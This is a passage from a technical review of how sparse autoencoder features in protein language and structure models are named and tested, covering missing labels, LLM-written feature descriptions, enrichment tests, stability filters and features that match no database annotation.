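Counting proteins is sometimes enough to reject the explanation that a feature's apparent false positives are missing labels. Suppose a feature fires on 2,000 human proteins and its supposed concept is the catalytic site of protein kinases. Biologists have searched the genome thoroughly and know of 437 human catalytic kinases, so about 1,500 of those proteins would have to be unrecognised kinases. The feature must therefore respond to something else. Many missing labels are plausible for the target sites of a single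 kinase, however, because the responsible kinase is unknown for most phosphorylation sites.

In such cases, the researcher needs evidence from outside the labels that produced the score. A fair check would go as follows.

1. State what the feature is supposed to represent, and fix the threshold.
2. Draw a random sample of the apparent errors, instead of picking the most convincing ones.
3. Draw a second sample of unlabelled residues on which the feature does not fire, matched for amino acid and type of protein.
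4. Have someone judge both samples without knowing which is which, using evidence that played no part in choosing or naming the feature.
5. Compare the share of true sites in the two samples.

The first sample also gives an estimate of precision. If the observed precision is 0.27 and 86% of the sampled errors are true sites, the estimate is 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.86 = 0.90. If only 20% are, it is 0.42. With a sample of 100, sampling error is small enough to distinguish these cases easily.

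The second sample prevents a different mistake, which is crediting a feature with finding missing labels that are nearly as common where it does not fire. Suppose a feature fires on some serine-proline pairs, and a new experiment finds phosphate on 30% of the unrecorded pairs on which it fires. If the experiment also finds phosphate on 29% of the pairs on which the feature does not fire, the feature adds almost nothing to a text search for the two letters. Jedryszek and colleagues' base rates serve the same purpose, although they cover all unannotated residues and not a matched sample.

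The best evidence depends on the property. For an ATP-binding feature, it could be the distance from each residue to ATP in experimental structures that curators have not yet used. For a function of the whole protein, it could be a laboratory screen. The organisers of the third CAFA used such screens as well as annotations added by curators, as Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) describe in *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction*.

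Waiting for new records is cheaper. Phan and colleagues built LAFA, a server that makes predictions from the data available on one date and scores them against experimental annotations that appear later. New data is released about every eight weeks, and the server can rescore the same predictions as annotations accumulate. It also runs simple baselines, including BLAST and existing annotations that lack experimental support. Its pilot covered 7,401 proteins that gained experimental annotations between September 2025 and March 2026.

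LAFA scores Gene Ontology terms for whole proteins, but the design would suit features too. A researcher could publish two lists of unrecorded sites, those where a feature fires and those predicted by BLAST, and count how many on each list gain an experimental record over the next few years. Labels copied by sequence similarity should not count, because they are not independent evidence. Curators study some families far more than others, so the control sites should come from the same families as the feature's sites.

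Without independent evidence, a feature's precision remains uncertain. For the feature with an observed precision of 0.27, a researcher can report only that the true value lies between 0.27 and 1, assuming the recorded labels are right. Treating the unrecorded firings as missing labels and raising the score would make the claim about the feature untestable, because every future error could be explained the same way.

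## How a feature gets the wrong name

Even with complete records, some features would still get the wrong name. A name like "catalytic histidine of protein kinases" combines several claims: that the residue is a histidine, that it is in a particular place, that the proteins are kinases, and that the histidine takes part in the reaction. A high F1 score can support one of these claims while another is false.

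### Too narrow and too broad

Simon and Zou grouped ESM-2 features that have similar dictionary entries. One group contains the three features that match the TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel, but only feature 1503 (F1 0.998) is specific to these receptors. The other two (F1 0.793 and 0.611) detect beta barrels in general, so naming them after the receptor is too narrow. With those scores, up to 34% of the first one's firings and 56% of the second's could lie outside the receptors.

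The list of concepts probably contributed to the error. Porins, which are channels in the outer membrane of the same bacteria, are also beta barrels. Swiss-Prot records their strands in its field for transmembrane regions, which Simon and Zou did not use for scoring, so a general barrel detector had little to match except the receptors. Scoring the three features against receptors and porins together would distinguish the general detectors from feature 1503, because the F1 of the general detectors should rise and that of feature 1503 should fall.

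A name is too broad when several features share it but respond to different things. Each of Simon and Zou's three kinase features reaches more than 0.8 of its maximum on the proteins that activate the others most strongly, so the three respond to much the same kinases. But only one of them prefers the helix and strand just before the catalytic loop. "Protein kinase" is true of all three, so a researcher who wanted to switch off that feature could not identify it from the name.

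Simon and Zou saw the difference by drawing the activations on one structure, protein kinase A. To include this difference in the features' names, someone could align the kinases in Swiss-Prot and count how often each feature fires at each position of the domain. A name such as "helix before the catalytic loop" would then be based on hundreds of proteins.

### The right residue in the wrong surroundings

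In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe features of the structure predictor Boltz-1. It described feature 354 as proline at structural boundaries, where one element of the fold ends and another begins. Every residue on which the feature fires strongly is a proline, but it fires on 86.5% of all the prolines in their set, so it barely distinguishes between them.

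About 29% of the prolines on which the feature fires lie at a boundary, slightly less than the share among all prolines (a ratio of 0.94). The better name is "proline". Reading examples would not easily reveal the mistake, because almost a third of all prolines lie at a boundary, so a handful of examples will usually include some.

### Names taken from the strongest examples

Features are usually named from the places where they fire most strongly. In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) give a language model only the top-activating examples of an ESM-2 neuron and ask for a hypothesis about what activates the neuron. A second model scores the hypothesis by using it to predict activations.

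A feature's name can fit its strongest activations but not its weaker ones, as with feature 484 in Boltz-1. The feature is described as runs of glutamine in disordered regions (stretches of the chain without a fixed fold). Above 60% of its maximum activation, 65% of its firings are on glutamine. Above 15%, it fires on half of all glutamines, but only 8% of its firings are on glutamine. Later layers of the network also receive the weaker activations, so these cannot simply be dismissed as noise.

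Testing a name on the strongest examples can hide this problem. Jedryszek and Crook calculated how well the amino acid alone ("1 on every histidine, 0 elsewhere") predicts the activations of ten features that fire on their preferred amino acid only in certain contexts. The median correlation with the real activations was 0.08 on random stretches of sequence, but 0.47 when half of the stretches were the feature's strongest examples. Those examples contain few of the many places where the preferred amino acid is present but the feature doesn't fire.

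One feature can also respond strongly to several different things. On its page *ESM-C layer 60 manifolds*, the company Goodfire plots the residues that most activate each of 24 dictionary entries fitted to layer 60 of ESMC 6B. Most of the plots have a dense middle with a few arms, and the arms often carry different annotations. For entry 8177, 30.1% of the annotated residues in one arm belong to the domain of unknown function DUF1214, against 0.7% in the other arms. This 44-fold difference fell to 16-fold on the half of the proteins that Goodfire had set aside. Across the entries, the arms together hold a median of 27.5% of the plotted residues. If entry 8177 were named after DUF1214, the name would describe only part of that minority.

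### Descriptions written by a language model

The dictionary has 10,240 features, too many for biologists to name by hand, so Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a random sample of 1,200. For each feature, Claude received a table of about 40 Swiss-Prot proteins. Ten came from the top tenth of the feature's activation range, two came from each of the lower tenths, and ten did not activate the feature. The weakly activating and inactive proteins help prevent Claude from naming a feature based only on its strongest activations. The table gave each protein's highest activation, the positions and amino acids where the feature was active, and the protein's Swiss-Prot record.

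To test a description of a feature, Simon and Zou gave it to Claude with the records of other proteins and asked Claude to predict the feature's highest activation in each one. The median correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.72. A correlation this high shows that a description contains information about which proteins activate the feature, but the test is much less informative about the description's details.

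Claude predicts one number per protein, so its score doesn't depend on where in the protein the feature fires. For feature 1503, the receptor detector, Claude's description places the activation on the loops that bind substrates outside the cell, and the correlation is 0.73. The Swiss-Prot match places it on the beta barrel. Because the loops join the barrel's strands, activation on a loop also counts towards the barrel label, so neither score can show whether Claude is right about the loops.

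Second, Claude sees the protein's name, family, function and annotated sites both when it writes the description and when it predicts activation. Feature 8704's description refers to catalytic motifs in protein kinases, particularly the proton acceptor, and Claude's predictions from it have a correlation of 0.75 with the feature's actual activation. A predictor could do well with the word "kinase" alone, since the records state which proteins are kinases.

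Imagine a test set with the same mix of activations as the table, in which the proteins whose highest activation exceeds 0.5 are exactly the kinases. A predictor that assigned 1 to every kinase and 0 to everything else would have a correlation of about 0.92 with the true values, even though it used no information about position or about differences between kinases.

Feature 8386 suggests that the records do matter. It responds to a structural motif, a helix built from repeats of six residues, that has no Swiss-Prot annotation and occurs in proteins with different functions. Its description predicted activation less well than two others that Simon and Zou show beside it, and they suggest this may be because the proteins share no function. Across features, the accuracy of a description was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (correlation 0.11). Simon and Zou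 conclude that descriptions can work for features without a good annotation match. The weak correlation also means that an accurate description is no evidence that its feature matches a concept at the level of residues.

An easy control would be to swap descriptions between similar features. If the description of feature 8704 predicts the activations of another kinase feature equally well, the phrase about the proton acceptor has not detectably improved the prediction. A stricter test would hide the protein names and ask the predictor which positions activate the feature, though the predictor would then need to infer a lot from the sequence.

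### The labels for ESMC's 16,384 features

Biohub used agents, language models that work through a task in several steps, to describe every feature of one autoencoder on layer 60 of ESMC 6B. According to Hu and colleagues, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and sorted the features into categories that included structural motifs (3,096 features), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and catalytic function (1,189).

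Yoo outlines the procedure in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides on the ESMC paper. The agents start with the Swiss-Prot proteins that activate a feature most strongly, along with their functional annotations and secondary structure. They propose a description, check it, and repeat, using several splits of the data and held-out proteins. This is more demanding than writing a description once, because a description that fits only the first examples should fail on the others. But the held-out proteins come from the same database, so the check would miss a mistake repeated across a whole family's annotations.

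Biohub's published table, *ESMC SAE Features*, describes each feature with a summary, its pattern of activation along the protein, and typical protein families. According to the table, these descriptions may miss nuances of features that have a complex meaning or limited activation in Swiss-Prot. For many features, the table also lists an activation threshold above which the description should be reliable, so a researcher who counts every non-zero activation as an instance of the description is using it outside its intended range. The table doesn't include measured accuracy for individual descriptions, so readers can't use it to tell well-tested labels from doubtful ones.

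Some of the descriptions are much easier to disprove than others. Feature 7 is described as marking one position in the seven-residue repeat of a coiled coil, a structure in which long helices wind around each other. If that is right, its activation should peak at every seventh residue, and a single plot could show that it doesn't. Feature 14 is described as marking a protein's main functional region, which may be the core of a folded domain or a short binding motif in a disordered stretch. Almost any activation would fit that description. Feature 9's description covers collagen repeats, helices that cross membranes, and stretches rich in proline or glycine, and the feature is active in about 24% of the 208 million proteins in UniRef90. The feature may respond to all of these things, or the agents may have added a phrase for each protein that did not fit. The description alone is not enough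 to tell which.

The proteins that the agents read also limit the labels. Feature 16 responds to small bacterial peptides, and its highest activation is 14.1 in UniRef90 but 9.6 among the Swiss-Prot proteins in the table. Feature 12's activation falls from 20.7 in the first listed Swiss-Prot protein to 8.5 in the fourth, but exceeds 23 in each of its top five UniRef90 proteins. Few well-annotated proteins activate this feature strongly, which may be partly why its description is broad, covering disordered ends of proteins from immune systems to large complexes.

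These labels then enter other research. Hu and colleagues found that feature 10312 was the most informative for distinguishing transferases, the enzyme class that includes kinases. Its description is the Walker A motif, "common to kinases and NTP-binding proteins". This motif is a phosphate-binding loop with the pattern GXXXXGK followed by threonine or serine. Many kinases that phosphorylate small molecules have it, but protein kinases bind ATP with a glycine-rich loop that does not fit the pattern, such as GQGCFG in Src. A reader who took "kinases" to include protein kinases would expect feature 10312 to fire on this loop in Src. Running ESMC on Src would show whether the description is too broad or the feature responds to both loops.

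### An odd-one-out test

A feature can respond to a consistent pattern and still have a wrong description. Jedryszek and Crook checked for these two things separately in Boltz-1, using autoencoders with 2,048 features from the study that had steered the model's helices and strands. They ran the model on Swiss-Prot proteins totaling 196,175 residues, drew a sample of rarely active features from layer 20 of the 48 Pairformer layers, and tested 141 of them.

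Each trial of the test contains five windows of 33 residues. Four windows come from different proteins and centre on places where the feature fires. The fifth, the intruder, comes from a protein that activates a different feature. Each window comes with highlighted residues, the protein's name and up to five nearby Swiss-Prot annotations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has to pick out the intruder without any description of the feature. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

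In the four real windows, the highlights mark the residues where the feature fires. For the intruder, Jedryszek and Crook copied a pattern of highlights from another of the feature's own windows, so that the positions would reveal almost nothing about which window was the intruder. A program that saw only the highlight positions then picked the intruder in 20.4% of trials. It could reach 80% when the intruder's highlights were placed at random.

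Twenty features already known to detect single amino acids served as controls for the test. An early version allowed Claude only 16 tokens (short pieces of text) for its answer, and the score was 0.17, no better than guessing. Raising the limit to 512 tokens increased the score to 0.97. Without these controls, the broken test would have made every feature look uninterpretable.

Claude was right in 34.3% of 5,640 trials. Jedryszek and Crook counted a feature as passing if Claude's accuracy on it was at least 0.5, and 17 of the 141 features passed. They then tried a rule that compares only which amino acids are highlighted in each window, with no access to the surrounding sequence, protein names or annotations. The rule was right in 36.3% of trials, slightly more often than Claude, and 16 of those 17 features also passed under the rule.

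| Method | Information used | Share of intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 0.200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | sequence, highlights, protein name, annotations | 0.343 |
| Residue rule | highlighted amino acids only | 0.363 |

Claude gained nothing measurable from the biological information. In the 150 trials where the intruder had the same most common highlighted amino acid as the other windows, its accuracy was 0.153. This may be partly because Claude was prompted to start with the simplest explanation, the identity of the amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acids, so that the intruder can be identified only from context. Passing the current test supports the "histidine" in a name like "zinc-binding histidine" but not the "zinc-binding".

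### From a description to a prediction

To test the context, Jedryszek and Crook asked Claude for a one-sentence description of each feature in a separate step. They divided each description by hand into a residue claim and a context claim, and matched the context to a category of Swiss-Prot annotation or structural label, before they calculated any results. "Zinc coordination by histidine or cysteine", for instance, predicts that the histidines and cysteines on which the feature fires will be zinc-binding sites more often than other histidines and cysteines. The measure is

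enrichment = (share of the feature's firings on the named residues that have the context) / (share of all such residues that have the context).

An enrichment of 1 means the feature finds the context no better than chance. Jedryszek and Crook accepted a claim if the whole 95% confidence interval was above 1. They computed the intervals by resampling whole proteins, because residues in the same protein are not independent.

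All 17 residue claims held, which was to be expected because Claude had seen the highlighted residues when it wrote the descriptions. One of the 17 descriptions, for a tryptophan feature, named no context. Of the context claims in the other 16, 11 held and five failed.

| Feature | Description | Enrichment for the context (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1817 | Histidine of the HRD motif | 114 (68–178) | holds |
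| 1499 | Lysine or arginine at a binding or active site | 20.3 (12.8–29.6) | holds |
| 1553 | Histidine or cysteine that binds zinc | 13.0 (9.2–18.1) | holds |
| 331 | Glycine in loops | 1.13 (1.07–1.19) | holds |
| 1237 | Glutamate at the start of a helix | 1.95 (0.70–3.47) | fails |
| 354 | Proline at structural boundaries | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | fails |

A claim about a feature can hold and still be a poor name for it. Feature 331 fires on glycines in loops only 1.13 times as often as chance predicts, so "in loops" adds very little to "glycine". A claim that fails the check may still be true. Feature 1237 fired on only seven glutamates at the start of a helix, so the interval for its enrichment includes both no enrichment and strong enrichment.

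Most of the failures came from graded features, which respond strongly to their amino acid in some places and weakly in many others. Seven of the 17 features are graded, and only two of their six context claims held. The other ten fire on a small share of their amino acid's occurrences, and nine of their context claims held. A language model that reads a few windows will find some context for either kind of feature, because every residue has surroundings. Measuring how much of its amino acid a feature covers would therefore be a quick way to flag context descriptions that may not hold.

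Claude had also seen Swiss-Prot annotations beside the windows, and some of those annotations were then used to test its descriptions. When Jedryszek and Crook removed the proteins Claude had seen and repeated the calculation, no result changed.

### The histidine of the HRD motif

Feature 1817 shows what a well-supported name looks like, and why the comparison group matters. Jedryszek and Crook report that it detects nine of the 23 HRD motifs in their set, with an enrichment of 114 among histidines. Their figures imply that it fired on 17 residues, all histidines, and that the set contains about 4,940 histidines. The calculation is

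among histidines: (9/17) / (23/4,940) ≈ 114

among all residues: (9/17) / (23/196,175) ≈ 4,516.

The second number is larger but misleading. A feature that fired on every histidine in every protein would have an enrichment of about 40 for the HRD motif on this scale, because one residue in 40 is a histidine and every HRD motif contains one. Comparing with histidines alone removes this factor, so the remaining 114 measures how well the feature distinguishes the HRD histidine from other histidines. The same correction lowers the zinc features' enrichments from between 23 and 79 to between 6 and 13.

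The name should also reflect what the feature misses. It detects 39% of the HRD motifs, and eight of its 17 firings are on other histidines. In proteins that contain an HRD motif it fires on no other histidine, so those eight must be in proteins without the motif. Some of these could be atypical kinases with a motif such as HGD, in which case the feature would be more accurate than its score indicates. At this threshold its precision is 0.53 and its F1 is 0.45, which is below Simon and Zou's cutoff, so the usual rule would not have assigned the name even though it is sound.

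Jedryszek and Crook's label calls the residue the "catalytic His", but the catalytic residue of HRD is the aspartate two places later. They note that Claude's input included the kinase's active-site annotation on that aspartate, which may be where "catalytic" came from. The enrichment test could not detect this error because it measured whether the feature fires on the histidine of an HRD sequence, not what that histidine does.

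The number of examples is also small. When Jedryszek and Crook removed every protein that had contributed a window to feature 1817, whether or not Claude had seen it, only two firings remained, and neither was on an HRD motif. Two firings are far too few to refute the name, but the support for it comes from the same small group of proteins that produced the feature's strongest firings. A larger set of kinases would be a better test.

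### Why a stability filter would have discarded it

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, so two autoencoders trained on the same activations learn partly different features. Researchers sometimes keep only the features that recur, reasoning that these are more likely to reflect the model than an accident of training. Jedryszek and Crook compared three autoencoders by matching each feature of the first with a partner in each of the other two and averaging the similarity of the dictionary entries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

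Keeping only features with a stability of at least 0.5 would have raised the pass rate on the odd-one-out test from 12% to 53% (nine of 17 features). But it would also have removed the HRD feature and the four features that detect zinc-binding residues, because all five features had stabilities between 0.21 and 0.41.

The stability filter favours features that activate on a large share of an amino acid's occurrences. For each of the 18 amino acids with more than one specific detector in layer 20, the detector with the largest share was stable, but only 29 of the other 78 detectors were. Amino acid detectors appear even in a model with shuffled weights, so the filter tends to keep the features that carry the least information about biology. An odd-one-out test makes the filter look better than it is, because the test mostly rewards features that activate consistently on one amino acid.

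A simpler filter, which kept features with at least half of their strong firings on one amino acid, did better on this sample. It retained 14 of the 17 features that passed, including the zinc features. It also missed the HRD feature, this time because the calculation required at least 20 firings and the feature had 17. Swiss-Prot has about a thousand times as many residues as the test set, so rare features like this one would have plenty of firings in a full search.

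A feature with low stability can still have the right name, because the name describes where one dictionary entry fires. But low stability weakens the broader claim that Boltz-1 itself has a separate unit for the HRD histidine. Jedryszek and Crook looked for groups of features in the other autoencoders that might together represent the same information, and found less overlap for the five motif features (0.13) than for amino-acid detectors (0.36). Another autoencoder might divide that information among its features differently.

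### Tests for a name before anyone uses it

Most naming errors have a specific remedy, and few of the remedies need new laboratory work.

1. Split the name into claims about the residue, its surroundings, the range of proteins and the biological role. Choose the label that will test each claim before looking at the scores.
2. Measure the context against other residues of the same type. For a feature named after the HRD histidine, compare with histidines. For one named after phosphorylated serines, compare with serines.
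3. Score the name against broader and narrower alternatives. A feature named for TonB-dependent receptors should do worse when porins count as correct, and a feature named for one part of the kinase domain should fire there and not at the other conserved sites.
4. Sample the whole range of activations, including places where the feature does not fire, and state the threshold above which the name holds.
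5. Test the name on proteins that had no part in choosing it and are not close relatives of those that did. If a language model makes the predictions, hide the protein's name and record, and ask for positions.
6. Leave out words for a role, such as "catalytic", unless experiments on the protein support them.

Protein structure can provide a further check, independent of the annotations used for naming. Silberg and colleagues align the local structures around the places where a feature fires to see whether they have a consistent shape. For a feature named after a binding pocket, similar shapes in unrelated proteins would support the name, while differing shapes would suggest that the feature responds to something in the sequence. Under these rules, feature 1817 would be called "histidine of the HRD motif, in some protein kinases", with its threshold, 39% recall and eight unexplained firings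 listed beside the name.

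## Features that match no annotation

A researcher can test a feature name such as "histidine of the HRD motif" because databases and alignments show where HRD motifs are, but most features have no name to test. Simon and Zou matched fewer than 20% of the features they extracted to Swiss-Prot concepts, which leaves more than 8,000 unlabelled features in each layer of the smallest ESM-2.

The number of features left unmatched depends on what counts as a label. Hu and colleagues note that language-model agents wrote a description for each of the 16,384 features in Biohub's main autoencoder, so all of them are nominally labelled. Setlur and colleagues found a statistically significant annotation for 93.5% of the features in layer 4 of the smallest ESM-2. They trained their own autoencoders, so their features differ from those Simon and Zou scored, but most of the gap between the two studies'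 results surely comes from the criterion. Simon and Zou required an F1 above 0.5, while Setlur and colleagues required only a score better than chance.

### What a list of labelled features leaves out

Researchers usually publish the features they can name, and those features agree with textbook biology even if others in the model do not. Suppose that 1,000 features help a model recognise kinases. Databases record what 200 of them respond to, such as the HRD motif and the glycine-rich loop, but have no record for the other 800. A researcher names 180 of the 200 and none of the 800. A paper about those 180 would suggest that the model recognises kinases much as a biochemist does, but it would cover only 18% of the features involved. Readers would not find out if the model relied mainly on a few of the remaining features.

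Features for rare things are especially likely to be excluded. When Simon and Zou had Claude describe features, they left out any feature for which fewer than 20 proteins had their peak activation in the top three tenths of the feature's range. This is sensible because a description needs examples, but it removes features specific to small protein families, which biologists have often studied least.

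Biohub's agents name every feature by mapping it onto known biology from protein databases, so a feature that represents an unrecorded mechanism is likely to get the name of the nearest recorded one. Mislabelling the feature is worse for discovery than leaving it unlabelled, because nothing marks it as an open question.

Researchers can use a circuit to measure how much a list of named features leaves out. In the contact-prediction circuits that Nainani and colleagues found in ESM-2, 71% of the components had no label, but the researchers could still estimate how much of the prediction depended on the labelled ones. Anyone who publishes such a list could report the same estimate for their own circuit.

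### From consistent firing to new biology

Unlabelled features are also the most interesting, since some might represent biology that nobody has described.

1. The feature fires on the same kind of site in many proteins.
2. It therefore responds to something biological.
3. No annotation matches it.
4. Biologists therefore do not know what it responds to.
5. The feature has revealed new biology.

Simon and Zou make a more careful claim, that such features could point to unrecognised motifs. The stronger version can fail at every step.

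Consistent firing is easy to overestimate because close relatives of one enzyme are not independent observations. The training objective can also produce consistency. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Motifs from Protein Language Model*, trained an autoencoder on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and added a term to the objective that rewards similar activations at neighbouring residues, because motifs often cover several residues in a row. Of the autoencoder's 40,960 features, 6,421 fired coherently across a representative set of proteins. These features are good candidates for motifs, but because the objective rewarded coherent firing, coherence alone is weak evidence that a feature represents a real motif.

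A feature can fire consistently without reflecting anything the model has learned. In Simon and Zou's copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, hundreds of features each fired reliably on one type of amino acid. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether unannotated features are noise, in Geneformer and scGPT, which are trained on gene activity in single cells, not on proteins. Between 95% and 98.5% of the unannotated features were active together with annotated ones. This is weak evidence of biological meaning, because nearly all the features fell into only 6 to 12 groups, so almost any feature would have shared a group with an annotated one. The paper concludes that most unannotated features are not random noise, but leaves open whether they are biologically meaningful.

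"No annotation matches" usually means that no single annotation in one database passed a cutoff. In a small database, this is the expected result for most features. Hou and colleagues count only 353 curated motifs in ELM, the collection of short linear motifs. They compared their features with the 270 motifs that had enough verified residues, counted a match when the AUROC exceeded 0.9, and found matches for 146 features. At least 97% of the coherent features therefore matched nothing in ELM, and most of them could not have matched. Even a perfect HRD detector would go unmatched, because ELM does not collect the catalytic motifs of enzymes.

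A feature that matches no annotation may still respond to something known, because papers describe many things that curators have not entered. If the feature does respond to a pattern that nobody has described, the discovery is a sequence pattern, and a biologist would have to show what the residues do before calling it a mechanism.

### Five explanations for an unlabelled feature

A feature that matches no annotation would be a discovery only if it represents a pattern that no one has recorded. It may instead be an artifact of the autoencoder, a quirk of the training data, a fragment of a known pattern, or a pattern that another database records.

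An autoencoder's settings affect which features it learns. For one layer of ESMC 6B, Biohub has released 30 autoencoders, covering every combination of six sparsity settings (16 to 512 active features per residue) and five dictionary sizes (8,192 to 131,072 features). A researcher could look for an unlabelled feature in all 30. If it appears in most of them, dictionary size is unlikely to explain it. If it appears in only one, the evidence for it is weaker but still useful, since the HRD feature in Boltz-1 was also unstable.

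Artifacts in the training data can produce very consistent features. Programs predict most protein sequences from genomes, and a program that misplaces the start of a gene will often make the same error in related species. The same stretch of amino acids then appears in many database entries although no cell makes it. A language model is likely to learn such a stretch because it recurs, but curators would not annotate it.

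Features that mark only part of a known pattern are probably common. Function seems to be tied to protein family in ESM-2's activations. *RumiFold* shows this with probes for active sites, scored by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect probe scores 1, and a random guess scores about the share of residues that are positive. For the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the probe scored 0.87 when training and test proteins came from a mix of families, but only 0.15 when the test families were new to it. A feature that marks the active site of one small family would be consistent with these results, but it would fail against a broad active-site label because it misses every other family.

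Conversely, Hou and colleagues' feature 27416 matches a broader pattern than any single record describes. It matches 17 different ELM motifs, all at the end of the protein chain. It is active at the end of the chain in 96% of 320 proteins with a known motif there, but also in 39% of randomly chosen proteins. Some of the randomly chosen proteins may have unrecorded motifs, and the feature may also respond to something that chain ends often share.

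When a feature matches no annotation in one database, another may have the missing annotation, as InterPro did for Simon and Zou's Nudix and peptidase S1 features. Sometimes the information is in the same database, but only as text. Simon and Zou found a cluster of glycosyltransferase features with no matching Swiss-Prot concept, and the Swiss-Prot entries for these proteins mostly record the activity only in text.

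An invented example shows how these explanations affect the odds of a discovery. Of 1,000 unlabelled features, 50 represent something truly unrecorded. A check for consistent firing removes most of the artifacts of the autoencoder but few of the other features. A search of more databases then removes 60% of the fragments and 90% of the features recorded in another database.

| Explanation | At the start | After the consistency check | After the wider search |
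|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the autoencoder | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Quirk of the training data | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Fragment of a known pattern | 350 | 315 | 126 |
| Recorded in another database | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| Truly unrecorded | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Share truly unrecorded | 5% | 8% | 15% |

Checking that a feature fires consistently raises the share only from 5% to 8%, because features that track fragments, data quirks or patterns recorded elsewhere also fire consistently. The wider search helps more. The real proportions are unknown, but consistency will add little whenever the other explanations also predict it.

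### More databases and local structure

Silberg and colleagues built a pipeline for this kind of wider search. They compared 10,240 features with more than 20 annotation sources, including hierarchical codes such as CATH's, so that a feature can match a label at the right level of detail. They also had a language model write descriptions, and they checked whether a feature activates on regions with the same three-dimensional shape.

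For the shape check, they compare neighbourhoods of 100 residues around the places where a feature fires, as Setlur and colleagues describe it. After superimposing two neighbourhoods, one can measure how far apart they are by the root-mean-square deviation,

RMSD = √( (1/N) Σ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖² ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the positions of the i-th matched residue in the two structures and N is the number of matched residues. A value of 1 or 2 Å means that the regions have nearly the same shape. The check needs no curator, so it works for features without a label and proteins without a record.

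Silberg and colleagues used this pipeline to identify at least 491 missing CATH topology annotations, which classify a domain by its overall fold. In each case, the protein has a recognisable structural motif but lacks the corresponding label. These corrections to CATH are useful, but by construction they are new examples of known folds, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an unlabelled feature represents a fold or motif that has no name.

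The pipeline also covers metagenomic proteins without annotations. Of the 10,240 features, 615 (6%) fired on regions of consistent shape in these proteins. Silberg and colleagues used these features to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to characterised ones. The search time does not grow with the size of the database, as it would if each new protein were compared with every known one.

A similar shape is good evidence of a similar fold but weaker evidence of a similar function. For example, a pseudokinase that has lost its catalytic aspartate would match an active kinase almost perfectly on this test. The 8,077 matches are therefore mainly predictions about structure, and each would need separate evidence about function. The matches are also weaker evidence if unrelated regions often pass the test, which could happen because simple arrangements such as helix bundles occur in many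 unrelated proteins.

Silberg and colleagues also examined what features add within known domains. They searched the literature with the help of a language model and found a more specific subdomain for six of eight features. Biologists had already described these subdomains in papers, but the database labels did not include them. Eight features are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result shows that a pattern missing from the databases may already be known.

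### Backbone geometry as a label

Setlur and colleagues ask whether the shape of the protein's backbone, rather than a curated annotation, predicts where a feature fires. A program can compute that shape for every residue of any protein with a structure, including proteins that nobody has studied.

They describe each residue by 44 numbers calculated mostly from a window of 21 residues centred on it. Most describe the path of the backbone, and one of them is curvature. Let cᵢ be the position of the central carbon atom of residue i. The direction of the chain there is

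Tᵢ = (cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₋₁) / ‖cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₋₁‖,

and the curvature is κᵢ = ‖Tᵢ₋₁ × Tᵢ‖, which equals the sine of the angle between two successive directions. A straight stretch has a curvature of 0, and a turn of 30° gives 0.5. Other numbers measure twist, flatness and contacts with distant parts of the chain. Five describe the mix of amino acids in the window. For each feature, Setlur and colleagues train a classifier made of 80 small decision trees to predict from these numbers which residues the feature fires on.

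In layer 4, the geometric classifiers beat chance for 92.8% of features. InterPro's residue labels did so for 61.5%, short sequence motifs for 77.6%, and simple rules about position in the chain, such as "among the first five residues" or "in the middle third", for 79.2%. It is unlikely that four fifths of ESM-2's features represent position in the chain, so a significant association may reveal little about what a feature represents.

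The strength of the predictions is more informative than their significance. A feature typically fires on about 1% of the residues in a protein, so a random classifier has a PR-AUC of about 0.01. In layer 4, 82% of the geometrically annotated features have a PR-AUC below 0.3. A classifier in this range can do many times better than chance and still predict poorly where the feature fires.

| PR-AUC | Share of annotated features in layer 4 | Approximate number of features |
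|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 81.7% | 7,760 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 12.2% | 1,160 |
| above 0.6 | 6.1% | 575 |

About 17% of all features in layer 4 have a geometric annotation that predicts at least moderately well. The share is smaller in layers 2 and 6 because more than 90% of the geometric annotations in those layers fall in the weakest group.

The significance test is also easy to pass. To estimate chance, Setlur and colleagues shuffle the firing labels among the residues of each protein. But features often fire on runs of neighbouring residues, whose windows have nearly the same geometry because two neighbours share 20 of their 21 window residues. Shuffling breaks up these runs, and scattered labels are easier to beat than a run in the wrong place. Sliding the whole pattern along the chain would be a fairer comparison. Setlur and colleagues did check a different weakness by retraining the classifiers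 on shuffled labels for layer 4, which reduced the number of significant features by only about 0.3%.

Another limit is that each feature is scored only on proteins where it fires strongly. The score therefore measures how well geometry predicts where the feature fires within those proteins, but not why it fires on them and not on others. Suppose a feature fires at the end of one particular helix in a single enzyme family. The classifier could predict where it fires from the shape of a helix end, even though thousands of other proteins have similar helix ends on which the feature never fires. The name "helix end" would correctly describe where the feature fires but would be much too broad.

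### Four features in one ATPase domain

Geometry is most useful where several features share a database label. Features 6775, 5508, 9608 and 8254 in layer 4 all match InterPro's "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". This domain binds ATP but is unrelated to the protein kinase domain, which contains the HRD motif. Setlur and colleagues compared the four features on one human protein, UniProt entry Q15120.

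| Feature | Where it fires in the domain |
|---|---|
| 6775 | The first and last thirds of a helix-rich region at one end |
| 5508 | The middle third of the same region |
| 9608 | The connections between two helix-rich regions |
| 8254 | The next helix-rich region, towards the end of the structure |

The four features' firing sites did not overlap in 81% of comparisons on proteins they share. Geometry describes each feature fairly well, with a PR-AUC above 0.65. Judged by the InterPro label alone, they would have looked like four detectors of the same thing.

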